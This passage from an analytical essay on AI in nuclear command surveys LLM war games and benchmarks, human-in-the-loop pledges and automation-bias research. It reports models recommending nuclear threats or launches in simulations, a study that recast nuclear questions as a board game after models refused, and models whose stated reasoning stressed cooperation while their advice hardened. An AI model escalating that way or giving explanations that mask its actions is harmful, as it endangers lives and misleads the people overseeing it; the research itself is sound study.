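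In one escalation scenario, conventional strikes have destroyed half of a country's nuclear arsenal. The model has to recommend no escalation, a threat or use of conventional force, or a threat or use of nuclear force. Across all the escalation scenarios, the share of answers that chose either nuclear option ranged from 8 per cent for Baidu's ERNIE to 23 per cent for Zhipu AI's GLM, both Chinese models. Nearly all of these answers recommended threats. No model recommended nuclear use in more than 2 per cent of its answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did.

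The answers were restrained but much less stable from run to run. All five runs agreed on only 43 per cent of the escalation prompts. For 24 per cent, the same model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others, and for 11 per cent its answers included both a nuclear option and no escalation at all. If a model recommends a nuclear threat one time in five, two command posts that each ask it once will get conflicting advice 32 per cent of the time (2 × 0.2 × 0.8) without knowing it.

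Part of this instability comes from the test settings. Jensen and colleagues shuffled the order of the options on every run and used a temperature of 1. Temperature controls how much chance affects a model's choice of words. A military command could set it close to zero and get nearly the same answer every time. But this consistency would be a poor kind of objectivity, because the evidence would support the answer no better than before and officers would no longer see how easily the model could have chosen differently.

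Consistent models were not necessarily cautious. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most consistent, with all five runs agreeing on 72 per cent of escalation prompts, yet it recommended both no escalation and nuclear use more often than any other model. A model's caution in a crisis also did not extend to other nuclear questions. Claude was among the least forceful models in escalation, but it advised against cooperating on arms control in more than half of its answers.

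The models' willingness to choose a nuclear option varied widely with the country making the decision. They chose one in 31 per cent of answers for North Korea, 20 per cent for Pakistan, 12 per cent for China and just under 10 per cent for the United States. GLM's rate was 55 per cent for North Korea and 13 per cent for the United States in otherwise identical situations.

The difference between countries may reflect their nuclear doctrines rather than prejudice. Pakistan threatens early nuclear use to deter a conventional attack, and a good adviser would take that into account. In a sample of answers that Jensen and colleagues examined, a quarter of those for China mentioned its policy of never using nuclear weapons first. But nobody can tell from the answers how much of the difference comes from doctrine and how much from a country's reputation in the training texts. An American staff that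 used such a model to predict North Korea's moves might be relying on an exaggerated picture of the country.

The country effect varies across studies. Elbaum and Panter describe an earlier benchmark by Jensen's team, covering 400 general foreign policy scenarios, in which models were most aggressive when they played the United States or Britain. The two studies used different models and questions, so their results do not contradict each other, but they make it hard to claim a general bias for or against particular countries.

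Wording affected the answers less than the country did. Jensen and colleagues added one sentence saying that national survival was at stake and another saying that some officials favoured a strategic nuclear strike. These additions raised the rate of nuclear answers by 8 percentage points for the Chinese model DeepSeek and by 4 points each for GPT-5.2 and GLM. The other five models showed no clear change. Supporters of AI can find some reassurance in those five results, since an insistent colleague might well have swayed human staff.

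### Why the results differ so much

Nuclear use in up to 95 per cent of games and in under 2 per cent of answers look like findings about two different technologies. Much of the gap comes from counting. The average game in *AI Arms and Influence* lasted about 16 turns with two players, which makes roughly 31 choices. If each choice had an independent 2 per cent chance of being nuclear use, the chance of at least one in a game would be

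1 − 0.98³¹ ≈ 47 per cent

With a 10 per cent chance per choice, it would be 96 per cent. The choices in a real game are not independent, because one strike makes another more likely. But a rate of around 10 per cent per action, close to the critique's upper limit, is enough to produce the famous figure. The two studies therefore differ by perhaps a factor of five, not fifty.

The rest of the gap probably comes from differences in design. Payne's models faced an opponent who was also escalating, they had a score to win, and in most games they had a deadline. In the benchmark, a model read one paragraph, gave one answer and never saw the consequences. The two studies used different versions of Claude and Gemini, but both used GPT-5.2. Rian Touchent's study of prompt language, in which a nuclear-armed country faces an opponent that cannot strike back, also used GPT-5.2.

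| Test of GPT-5.2 | What it chose |
|---|---|
| Payne's games without a deadline | Tactical nuclear use or a higher rung in 1 of 6 games |
| Payne's games with a deadline | Tactical nuclear use or a higher rung in 8 of 8 games |
| The benchmark's escalation scenarios | A nuclear threat in 15% of answers, nuclear use in under 0.01% |
| Touchent's game, in English | A nuclear launch in 90 of 90 runs |

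None of these rows is enough on its own to judge how dangerous GPT-5.2 would be as an adviser. Someone could make it look safe or reckless by choosing which test to report, and still report the result accurately.

A test can also push models towards peace. In *Increasing AI Explainability by LLM Driven Standard Processes* (2025), an LLM played both sides of the Cuban Missile Crisis, and software worked backwards from the possible outcomes to find each side's best move. Across 60 runs, 93 per cent of the resulting paths ended in de-escalation. The test was meant to reproduce the historical outcome, which the model would have known from its training, so the result is weak evidence of good judgement.

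### Reasoning in Japanese

An objective assessment should not change with the language of the prompt. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, gave nine models the same problem in English, Japanese, French and Portuguese. Two imaginary countries, Alpha and Beta, are competing for a resource, and only Alpha has nuclear weapons. The model advises Alpha in the last round, when launching would destroy Beta and guarantee victory without any possible retaliation. In the instructions, Touchent told the models that Alpha's leaders expect to win, and did not mention civilians or ethics.

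In one version, where Alpha was already far ahead and would win anyway, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40 per cent of runs in English and in none in Japanese. When the two sides were level, it launched in 93 per cent of runs in English and 17 per cent in Japanese. When Alpha was losing and could win only by launching, the language made little difference, and Sonnet launched in 97 per cent of runs in English and 90 per cent in Japanese. When Alpha was already winning, Gemini 3.1 Pro launched less often in Japanese than in English, but more often in French and Portuguese, in which it launched in every run.

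Touchent then tested the language of the reasoning separately from the language of the prompt, again using the version in which Alpha is already winning. With an English prompt, Sonnet launched in 93 per cent of runs when he told it to reason in English and in 37 per cent when he told it to reason in Japanese. The prompt was the same, so a faulty translation cannot explain the drop. He had not set out to test the effect of the instruction itself, but telling Sonnet to think carefully in English more than doubled the launch rate, from 40 per cent with an English prompt and no instruction about reasoning.

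The reasoning in Japanese often mentioned a moral cost or millions of lives, which the prompt did not include. Even in English, Sonnet launched in only 1 of the 13 runs in which it used moral vocabulary, compared with 11 of the other 17. This is some evidence that a model may give weight to the consequences it mentions. It is not proof, because the model produces the reasoning and the choice together, and Touchent drew up the list of moral words after reading the answers. He suspects that the Japanese vocabulary of the atomic bombings plays a part, but no model mentioned Hiroshima or Nagasaki, and he could not inspect the training data.

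Five of the nine models launched nuclear weapons in most runs regardless of language, and four of those five did so in nearly all runs, even when launching gained Alpha nothing. Critics of incomplete objectives would predict this, since the instructions set victory as the goal and did not mention deaths. But Touchent presented the task as a board game because several models, especially Sonnet, refused to answer a direct question about nuclear use. Destroying an imaginary country in a board game harms nobody, and a person who did it would be playing well. The change between languages is harder to dismiss on these grounds, because the game was just as imaginary in Japanese.

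### Making models more cautious

Elbaum and Panter think that alarm about models escalating is premature, because users can reduce the problem themselves. They repeated Rivera's calm scenario with Mistral-7B, a small model with little safety training. Lowering the temperature from 1 to nearly zero cut the average escalation score by 48 per cent. A short instruction to think about ways to de-escalate before acting cut it by 57 per cent. A more neutral instruction, to balance the country's goals against the risk of unwanted reactions, cut it by 28 per cent, and a summary of research on escalation cut it by only 8 per cent.

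These are large effects for fewer than 50 extra words. The instruction to de-escalate also eliminated nuclear attacks, but there were few to begin with. The unmodified model averaged 0.08 nuclear actions per country in each simulation, or about six across eight countries and ten runs. The countries still became more aggressive over the 14 days, but more slowly. These results are also for one small model, and Elbaum and Panter acknowledge that other models would need their own tests.

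The score measures only escalation, so the experiment cannot show whether the calmer countries still protected their interests. Payne's open-ended games suggest that they might not have. GPT-5.2 showed restraint in those games, and its opponents responded by taking its territory. A de-escalation prompt may still be the right choice for a nuclear adviser, but it builds its writer's value judgement into the system. If 50 words can halve a model's aggression, a worried or ambitious officer could presumably raise it just as easily, and the leader who read the advice might never see the prompt.

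### Models and people

In *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (Panda and Reddie, 2026), Ankit Panda of the Carnegie Endowment and Andrew Reddie of the University of California, Berkeley, object to how people have interpreted these experiments. They argue that war games are a method for studying human judgement under pressure, and that their value lies in how the players argue, what they overlook and what they say in the discussion afterwards. In their view, a game played by LLMs produces data about LLMs but little evidence about a crisis between human leaders.

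This is a serious objection to using thousands of simulated wars to forecast a real one, as Keay's work partly does. It does not apply when the experiments are used to test a model as a possible adviser, because the model's own behaviour is then what we want to know about. Panda and Reddie themselves see LLMs as useful for writing scenarios, suggesting how an adversary might respond to human players, and analysing the notes.

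They also suggest that the escalation may come from the training data. The classic books on nuclear strategy, by Schelling, Kahn and others, are mostly about threats and resolve. Much less has been written about how to accept defeat or stop a nuclear war after the first few weapons have been used. Governments also exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on others believing it, and they discuss their doubts in private meetings that never reach the training data. A model trained on the public record would therefore learn this exaggerated willingness.

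Panda and Reddie consider it plausible but unproven that models' behavior in nuclear crises reflects the classic texts in their training data. Nobody has tested this by training a model on different texts. The explanation is consistent with the finding that models make nuclear threats far more readily than they recommend nuclear use. It doesn't explain the differences between models as well, since the big developers have presumably all trained on the same classics. Later training must matter too. Payne suspects that human feedback gave GPT-5.2 a high threshold for escalation, which a deadline could overcome, but he cannot confirm this from outside OpenAI.

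The largest gap in this research is the lack of a human baseline. *AI Arms and Influence* has no human players, and Jensen and colleagues have no human answers to their scenarios. We therefore do not know whether officers would choose nuclear threats or nuclear use more or less often than in 8 to 23 per cent of cases, or whether the same officer would give the same answer five times. The research on clinicians and formulas suggests that people would not be very consistent either. We also cannot assume that people would always refuse to use nuclear weapons. In *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran* (2017), Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino found that most Americans would approve of a nuclear strike on an Iranian city to save American soldiers, although survey respondents do not bear a president's responsibility.

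*LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik et al., 2026) is the closest recent comparison, though it is not about nuclear weapons. Six models received the same briefings and options that groups of American MBA students had received in four exercises, including one on Taiwan and one on the Arctic. In the first round, the models chose the same action as the students in 25 to 54 per cent of cases. In the second, they did so in only 16 to 33 per cent, about as often as random choices would have, since each decision had three to six options.

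Both the models and the students chose harsher actions in the second round, but the models' explanations were mostly about cooperation, stability and reducing risk. An official who read only the explanations could have missed that the advice was becoming more severe. Solopova and colleagues measured how closely the models agreed with students, who were not generals, and did not measure the quality of either group's choices. The models may therefore have been right where the two groups differed.

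Past government decisions are another baseline for judging models' behavior. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) compares models' moves in a simulated dispute over Greenland with what governments did in territorial disputes involving superpowers between 1945 and 2015. Those decisions had real consequences, but none of the disputes ended in nuclear war, so the comparison is less useful for studying nuclear use. Jensen and colleagues would like experts to answer their scenarios, and expect to need a large number because experts disagree sharply with one another.

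The newest OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models in these experiments are GPT-5.2, the Claude 4.6 family and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and all three companies have since released stronger ones. The newer models may be steadier, but greater ability alone is no reason to expect more restraint, since Xu and colleagues found that better reasoning did not help. A military command would also add its own instructions, documents and software to any model it bought. Jensen and colleagues recommend testing that complete system separately, because it could behave quite differently from the model alone.

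## Whether a human in the loop keeps an independent judgement

An LLM that recommends a nuclear strike is dangerous only if somebody acts on its advice. Many officers, diplomats and scholars therefore take a middle position, in which AI may help with some nuclear tasks but a person must make the decision. This is usually called having a "human in the loop". The Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* quotes a 2012 Pentagon definition, under which a weapon with a human in the loop can engage only targets that a human operator has selected and authorised. A system with a human "on the loop" can act without waiting for approval, but the human can stop it.

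### Where Lin would allow AI

Herbert Lin (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, works out the middle position in practical terms. Lin, who studies technology and security at Stanford, thinks it absurd to let a computer decide to launch and harmless to let a word processor complete a sentence in a report. He offers five principles for the uses in between:

1. People remain the most important part of nuclear command.
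2. Nobody can judge the risks of AI in command and control without looking at the rest of a country's nuclear posture.
3. States are very unlikely to agree on acceptable limits to AI that threatens each other's nuclear forces.
4. Each state can reduce the risks of its own AI by choosing its uses carefully.
5. In some uses, AI can strengthen human control.

The second principle matters most for countries with missiles in silos. A state that keeps such missiles may feel it has to launch them before they are hit, so a false warning from its software could start a war. Without silo missiles, a false warning would be much less dangerous. The third principle rests on the difficulty of verification. Software cannot be checked by satellite, and Lin thinks a determined government could disguise its code even from inspectors on site. For the fifth principle, he suggests software that flags signs of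 unreliability among people who handle nuclear weapons, or that recognises them by their walk before a door opens.

Lin's fourth principle comes with six conditions that make a use of AI less risky: mistakes have small consequences, companies already do something similar, people have time to review the output, there is a clear truth to check it against, the rest of the system works without the AI, and a separate safeguard can contain a failure. Predicting when a missile part will break meets nearly all of these conditions. Software that filters out false missile tracks meets some of them, since operators soon learn which tracks were real, but its mistakes could have very serious consequences. Software that recommends a response to an attack meets hardly any.

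Lin would judge a proposal by how many of the conditions it meets, because the conditions can't be measured in a common unit. Counting them is useful as a first test, but it is a poor final test because high stakes would weigh no more against a proposal than the lack of a commercial equivalent.

### What governments have promised

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have publicly accepted some form of human control. The statements collected by the Arms Control Association differ in how much of the process they cover.

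| State | What it has said | Does it cover the information behind the decision? |
|---|---|---|
| United States | In May 2026, that a human stays "in the loop" for informing and executing the president's decisions | Yes |
| United Kingdom, France | In August 2022, jointly with the United States, that humans stay in control of actions critical to informing and executing decisions | Yes |
| Pakistan | In 2024, endorsed a summit text with nearly the same wording | Yes |
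| China | In November 2024, jointly with the United States, that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons | Not mentioned |
| India | In February 2026, that decisions about nuclear weapons will remain under human control | Not mentioned |
| Russia | In 2026, that human involvement and judgement play a decisive role in the nuclear field | Unclear |
| Israel, North Korea | No pledge listed | No |

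A leader who approves a machine's recommendation in ten seconds has kept control of the decision, which is all that the US-China statement requires. If people must also control the actions "informing" the decision, they have to take part in assessing the warning and preparing the options. The United States has promised human control of those actions since 2022, and the Trump administration's statement of May 2026 renewed the promise. In the defence act for 2025, Congress asked for human action only in executing the president's decisions.

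None of these promises has an agreed definition, and the Arms Control Association knows of no active talks among the major nuclear states on how to put them into practice. Some also leave room for change. *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025) quotes the commander of Russia's land-based missile forces, who said in December 2024 that replacing a human in the decision was "currently impractical". He said this was because nobody had fully studied the technology, so more research could weaken his objection.

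The American standard is also looser outside nuclear command. SIPRI (2026), a peace research institute in Stockholm, notes that the United States refers to human control over nuclear decisions but only to human judgement over the use of conventional force. Officials prefer the word "judgement" because nobody can control a weapon continuously from launch to impact. The difference could matter for nuclear decisions too, since some systems serve both nuclear and conventional forces.

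### Votes at the United Nations

On 1 December 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted a non-binding resolution, proposed by Mexico, demanding that people keep control and oversight of nuclear command systems, including any that use AI. According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*, 118 states voted for it, 9 voted against and 44 abstained. Six of the nine opponents have nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France, Israel and North Korea. The other three were Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic. The remaining nuclear-armed states, Pakistan, India and China, abstained. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states nevertheless say they accept the principle of human control.

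*Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus* (Mennesson and Harjani, 2026) describes several nuclear states' reservations about the resolution. France, the United Kingdom and the United States objected that the text left out the possible benefits of AI for nuclear command, and China reasoned similarly. Russia thought the nuclear states should discuss the matter among themselves first. Pakistan wanted the resolution to cover dangers beyond command systems, and to recognise that nuclear states differ in how they run these systems and how much they disclose. Mennesson and Harjani suspect that the nuclear states also wanted to avoid new expectations about their conduct, even non-binding ones. The resolution does urge them to publish national policies on human control.

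The objection about benefits was partly sincere. Japan abstained because it wanted a better balance between risks and opportunities, according to the United Nations transcript *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025). Switzerland voted in favour but thought the text should have explained better how AI might reduce the risk of nuclear war and what is special about human control of nuclear weapons. Egypt, another supporter, complained that Mexico had weakened the text to win over the nuclear states, which rejected it anyway.

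The United States has become less willing to discuss military AI at the UN. *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) reports that it supported a broader resolution in 2024 but opposed the next one a year later, arguing that it could lead to centralised global control of the technology. In the 2026 debate, American diplomats called the UN the wrong place to discuss military superintelligence, according to PressAfrik's *Guerre numérique et IA militaire*. In December 2026, the 75 parties to the treaty banning nuclear weapons also called for human control of these weapons, but the nuclear powers did not attend, according to Periódico Zócalo's *Piden 75 países mantener bajo control humano las armas nucleares*.

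Some governments without nuclear weapons distrust the principle of human control. Su and colleagues report that officials from these governments worried, in closed meetings, that praising it would make a human decision to use nuclear weapons look legitimate. The United States was seeking their support for its 2023 declaration on military AI, and therefore left out a sentence on nuclear decisions.

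### SIPRI's proposals

In a report for SIPRI, Su and colleagues want to turn these general promises into rules. Nuclear-armed states would identify which features of AI systems they find destabilising and work out what human control means for each function, such as warning or targeting. They would also adopt common testing standards, publish their policies and set up hotlines for AI incidents. Su and colleagues also suggest a shutdown mechanism for AI in nuclear systems, like the one AI companies promised in Seoul in 2024 for models whose risks prove intolerable.

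The most concrete proposal is a ban on autonomous nuclear weapons, such as the nuclear-armed underwater drone that Russia is reportedly developing. The ban might have to cover every autonomous vehicle able to carry a nuclear warhead, because a government could otherwise claim its drones carried only conventional weapons. Su and colleagues think no autonomous nuclear system is in operation yet, which should make a ban easier to accept.

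Lin's doubts about verification apply to the ban and the testing standards, but less to the hotlines and published policies, which are useful even when governments do not fully trust each other. The ban would also not cover the ordinary case, in which a president reads an AI-written assessment and then orders a strike, because this does not involve an autonomous weapon.

### Deciding from a machine's picture

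Lin describes a system in which AI processes and combines all the satellite and radar data, then sends the national leader a confident recommendation, with nobody else involved. The leader is formally in the loop, but everything he knows about the attack comes from the AI.

An AI system could limit the choices a commander considers. Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association worries that commanders under pressure will receive algorithm-generated menus that omit the more creative options. A commander who chooses freely from three options on a screen may not realize that a fourth, such as a naval quarantine or a private offer to the adversary, was left out.

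The value of a human check depends on how many of the machine's mistakes the person catches. Let *e* be the share of recommendations that are wrong, and *c* the share of wrong recommendations that the person rejects. The share of all recommendations that are wrong and still get through is

*e* × (1 − *c*)

Suppose a machine makes 10,000 recommendations and 100 of them are wrong. If the person reviewing them catches 90 per cent of the mistakes, 10 get through. If he catches half, 50 get through. If he has no other information and always trusts the machine, all 100 do. A government could keep its promise of a human in the loop in all three cases, because it has promised only that a person will decide, not how many of the machine's mistakes that person will catch.

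Lin thinks that in the false alarm of November 1979, an AI that combined all the warning data would almost certainly have mistaken the training tape for a real attack. He is right if all its data came through the computer running the tape. But radar sites were reporting no detections, and software that received their reports separately would have had the same conflicting evidence as the officers.

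### What experiments show about people

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. It leads people to miss problems the machine fails to report and to follow its wrong advice. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had students monitor instruments in a simulated flight. Some had a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to report an event, students with the aid noticed it 59 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent for students without the aid.

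Experience doesn't necessarily stop people from trusting a false automated warning. In a 1998 study by Mosier and colleagues, airline pilots in a simulator received a false engine-fire warning while their other instruments showed a healthy engine. All those who faced the warning shut the engine down. About two-thirds later remembered at least one other sign of fire, although there had been none. Similarly, a leader who asks whether anything else confirms a nuclear attack might get an honest but mistaken yes.

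In a more recent experiment, *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 breast scans with suggestions that supposedly came from AI. The most experienced group was right on 82 per cent of scans when the suggestion was correct, but on only 46 per cent when it was wrong. The least experienced group's accuracy fell from 80 per cent to 20 per cent. Experience helped, but even the most experienced radiologists followed many wrong suggestions on scans of a kind they read every working day, and no officer has comparable practice at recognising a nuclear attack.

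People can also trust software too little. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey found that people who had seen a formula make errors often stopped using it, even when it was more accurate than they were. They forgave human forecasters more easily. An officer who has dealt with several false alarms from new warning software might therefore dismiss a real one.

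Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn studied both distrust of AI and over-reliance on it in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), an experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile. Some then received advice from a human analyst or an AI system and could change their answer. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little relied on it too much, and this over-reliance levelled off among the most knowledgeable. The difficulty of the task and whether the experimenters described the adviser as highly competent also affected participants' decisions.

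The participants were members of the public looking at pictures, with no lives at stake, so the size of the effects is a poor guide to how people would behave in a command post. The shape of the curve is more useful, and it implies that a senior official who has had one enthusiastic briefing on AI may be more likely to over-trust it than a colleague who has had none.

A larger body of evidence raises a problem for the middle position. In *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (2024), Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined the results of 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone, and the losses were concentrated in decision-making tasks. The combination tended to outperform both when people were better than the AI, but adding a person tended to make the results worse when the AI was better.

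Average accuracy is the wrong measure when one kind of mistake could start a nuclear war, so a machine's better average is not enough reason to remove the human, though supporters of more automation could conclude that it is. A person who can only veto a machine's recommendation to launch may make more mistakes than the machine overall, but he cannot add a mistaken launch to those the machine would have made. He may, however, block a justified response. Whether to accept that risk again depends on a judgement about how bad each error is, which the experiments cannot settle.

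### A nuclear crisis played three times

The European Leadership Network, a security think tank, held a workshop that came closer to nuclear command. *Towards a better understanding of human bias in nuclear decision-making* (Pogrebna and Paul, 2026) describes how analysts, former military advisers, behavioural scientists and technology developers worked in groups, each playing the same simulated crisis three times. The first round had ordinary intelligence updates and diplomatic options. The second added deepfakes, AI-generated misinformation and cyber disruption. The third kept these and added an AI tool that flagged points where bias might enter but made no recommendations.

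The participants named seven biases that they thought mattered most in a nuclear crisis:

- believing that one can control events more finely than is possible (illusion of control)
- assuming that the adversary is deceitful (inherent bad faith)
- seeing one's own moves as defensive and the same moves by the other side as aggressive (peaceful defensive images)
- filling gaps in the evidence with expectations (perceptual bias)
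- deferring to senior or confident colleagues (interpersonal bias)
- trusting one's own judgement or systems too much (overconfidence)
- planning for the most catastrophic possibility, however unlikely (worst-case thinking)

Some of these were visible among the participants. Before the game began, they assumed that conciliatory signals would be tricks, and confident speakers tended to take charge of the discussions.

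The groups' trust in AI depended on whether its output matched what they expected. They took matching output as support, and one participant said that it "confirmed what we were already thinking". They mostly set aside output that conflicted with their expectations. Few asked what assumptions the model was built on or how they would notice an error in it.

The habit of believing software only when it confirms a fear can do harm even if the software is good. Suppose a group puts the chance of an attack at 50 per cent and consults software that is right 80 per cent of the time, whether or not there is an attack. A report of an attack should raise the group's estimate to 80 per cent, and a report of no attack should lower it to 20. The two reports are equally likely, so the estimate should still average 50 per cent. But a group that believes the alarming report and ignores the reassuring one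 will estimate 80 per cent half the time and 50 per cent the other half, an average of 65. With software that is right 95 per cent of the time, the average would be 72.5, so more accurate software would make this group overestimate the danger by more.

The workshop is weak evidence of how often this happens. It was small, and Pogrebna and Paul do not give the number of participants or measure any effect. Many of the findings are participants' opinions about what real leaders would do. The groups also played the rounds in the same order, so any improvement in the third could have come from practice. Still, the selective trust in AI seen in the workshop is consistent with the experiments on both over-trust and distrust, and it suggests that the same people can show both within an hour.

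### The Iran campaign and the school in Minab

The 2026 war against Iran is a practical example of how faster analysis affects human review. The Pentagon used AI to support intelligence analysis and planning, according to War on the Rocks. Agahi adds that the software helped identify possible targets and greatly reduced targeting time.

Faster targeting leaves less time to check each target unless commanders add people or limit the number of targets. Suppose 20 analysts each spend eight hours a day checking targets. If software proposes 20 targets a day, they can spend eight hours on each, but if it proposes 800, they have only 12 minutes. A person still approves every strike, but can't learn much about a target in that time.

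On 28 February 2026, a strike on an elementary school in Minab, southern Iran, killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. Agahi cites the strike to warn about relying on AI-generated assessments without verifying the intelligence behind them.

The deaths occurred in a campaign that used AI, but it is not established that AI had any part in choosing the school. To call the strike a case of automation bias, we would need to know whether software proposed the building, what the officers saw on their screens, what other information they had and how long they took. An out-of-date target list could lead to the same result without any AI. If software did propose the building from such a list, the fault would lie partly in the data and partly with whoever approved the target without a fresh check.

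An older case is much better documented. In March 2003 an American Patriot air defence battery shot down a British Tornado jet near the Iraqi border, killing both crew members. The system had classified the aircraft as an incoming missile, and the battery's operators had very little time to decide whether to fire. A Pentagon advisory panel, the Defense Science Board, later found that the Patriot worked largely automatically and that the Army had trained its operators to trust the software. That training discouraged the human in the loop from checking the system's judgement independently.

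### Showing doubt and reasons

The obvious remedy is to make the AI system show how uncertain it is. In July 2026, a group of Nobel laureates and other experts met in Rome and appealed for limits on AI in nuclear operations. The European Leadership Network's *Beyond the Rome Declaration* then set out minimum requirements for decision-makers. They must know when AI has produced an assessment, be able to challenge its assumptions and confidence levels, and have the authority and time to disregard it.

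Even the first requirement is difficult to meet, because the label would have to be kept each time someone rewrites the text. An AI summary of radar data may go into an analyst's report, which a staff officer then shortens for a briefing. By the time the president hears it, nobody in the room may know which sentence came from a machine.

People do not necessarily question a number they are shown. Workshop participants feared that leaders would treat probability estimates as objective truth, and found that clear graphs made the software seem more credible even when they could not see its reasoning. Explanations can also make people more willing to accept an AI's advice. *Does the Whole Exceed Its Parts?* (Gagan Bansal and colleagues, 2021) found that people who saw an AI's reasons were more likely to accept its recommendation, whether it was right or wrong.

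*To Trust or to Think* (2021), by Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos, tested ways to make people think before accepting an AI's suggestion, such as asking them to decide before they saw it or making them wait for it. People followed wrong suggestions less often with these designs than when they simply received an explanation, but they liked them least. In a command post, officers could record their own reading of a warning before the software displayed its estimate. This would take time, which they may not have during a missile attack, but most of a crisis happens before any missile is launched.

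### Second channels and training

Another remedy is a second, independent source of information, like the direct sensor feeds that Strategic Air Command's duty officer had to check after June 1980. An AI system that merged the feeds before anyone saw them would remove this check. A better arrangement would keep at least one feed out of the software and give it to staff who had not seen the system's output. A call to the adversary is also an independent source if somebody answers, which is a good reason to take SIPRI's proposal for hotlines seriously.

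Telling officers to be careful is not enough to prevent automation bias. Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed the research in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010) and concluded that the bias affects experts and teams as well as beginners, and that training and instructions could not prevent it. The kind of training still matters. In a 2008 experiment by Elin Bahner, Anke-Dorothea Hüper and Manzey, 24 people learned to run a simulated industrial process with an automated aid. Those who experienced failures of the aid during training checked its advice more thoroughly afterwards, although the risk of automation bias remained.

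Nuclear crews could train in the same way, with exercises in which the software sometimes gives a wrong answer with high confidence and sometimes a right answer that everyone doubts. Exercises with only false alarms would teach crews to ignore the software. Leaders are harder to train than crews because they have less time and change with elections. If Horowitz and Kahn are right about people who know a little about AI, one short course might leave a new president trusting the software too much.

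The tool in the third round of the European Leadership Network's workshop would flag possible biases in the leaders' discussion, rather than tell them that the chance of attack is 91 per cent or that they should wait. It might point out that nobody has considered an innocent explanation, or that the group settled on its view as soon as the most senior officer spoke. Leaders have less reason to defer to such a tool, since it gives them no answer to accept. But its designers still choose which biases it flags. A tool that often warned of worst-case thinking and rarely of overconfidence would in effect give advice, because it would push the group towards calm.

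Nobody can say yet whether the tool works. A proper test would give it to half the groups at random, include real attacks as well as false alarms, and measure how well the groups told the two apart.

### The people who configure the system

Much of what a president sees will depend on people who are not in the room, whom *Integrators at War* (Müller, Chiodo and Sienknecht, 2025) calls integrators. They fit AI into an existing organisation, tell developers what users need and teach users how to read the output. After a failure, investigators tend to blame a design fault or a user's error and overlook the integrators.

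Müller and colleagues use Japanese codes in the Second World War as an example. In 1942 American codebreakers suspected that "AF" in Japanese messages stood for Midway. They arranged a false report that the island was short of water, and soon read a Japanese message saying the same of AF. A year later, Japan trusted its codes enough to transmit Admiral Yamamoto's full travel schedule, which the Americans used to shoot down his plane. Müller and colleagues blame poor integration for both losses, because better-taught users would have changed their code words and sent less information.

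They think AI that advises on going to war is harder to integrate than a secret code. Users of a code want it to keep their messages from the enemy, and they may find out if it fails. Leaders often can't say exactly what they want from an AI adviser beyond good advice, and after a pre-emptive strike nobody can check what the adversary would have done without it. An integrator could therefore set up such a system badly and never find out.

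Integrators have considerable influence over *c*, the share of mistakes that people catch. To raise it, they can keep a raw sensor feed on the screen, hide the machine's estimate until the officers have recorded their own, and add a button that asks for options the software ranked low. They can also undo all of this by changing a few settings. As reported earlier, fewer than 50 words of instructions could halve a model's aggression, so whoever writes those instructions influences the advice in every later crisis.

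Kimball would require military officials to report regularly on their AI tools and would have independent auditors examine the tools. He also suggests automated "firebreaks" that would block AI-enabled actions leading towards nuclear use. A firebreak could stop software from moving forces or sending an order, but not from persuading a person to do it. The audits could cover more than a firebreak does if the auditors examined the whole installation. If they tested only the model, they would miss the instructions it receives, the order in which it lists the options, and the threshold below which the system doesn't display a missile track.

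## Whether faster analysis gives leaders more time, and the case for automatic retaliation

Generals Cotton and Neuman value AI's speed for different reasons. Cotton wanted his staff to prepare options in minutes instead of hours, which could give a president more time to consider them. Neuman, who said that America would lose without AI, was worried about falling behind. Faster processing can give leaders more time to deliberate, but the same software can also create pressure to act before the adversary does, which leaves them less time.

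Horowitz explains the difference with the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's distinction between fast, intuitive judgement and slow, deliberate reasoning. If software recognises a launch sooner, a leader has more time to deliberate. But if AI also speeds up conventional war, a government may fear losing its army or its leaders before it can make a reasoned decision about nuclear weapons. It might then plan to launch on warning, or authorise lower-level commanders in advance to use nuclear weapons (pre-delegation). Horowitz adds that nuclear war plans already allow for conventional defeat and very little time to decide, so faster conventional war may change less than people fear. The danger is greater if conventional and nuclear forces share a command network, because an attack on one could cripple the other.

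### Which minutes AI can save

Suppose a president wants to be able to launch before the incoming missiles hit. The time left for thinking is then

thinking time = flight time − detection − assessment − briefing − carrying out the order

The example below compares two imaginary attacks, one with a flight time of 30 minutes and one, launched from a submarine near the coast, with a flight time of 10 minutes. The length of each stage is invented to illustrate the calculation.

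| Stage | Without AI | With AI | What limits the saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rocket climbs until a satellite detects its heat | 1 min | 1 min | Physics |
| Officers assess the warning | 4 min | 1 min | Little, if they trust the software |
| Staff reach the president and explain the options | 5 min | 3 min | How fast people can talk and listen |
| Crews receive the order, check it and launch | 5 min | 5 min | Safeguards and the missiles themselves |
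| **Time to think, 30-minute flight** | **15 min** | **20 min** | |
| **Time to think, 10-minute flight** | **None (5 min short)** | **None (0 min)** | |

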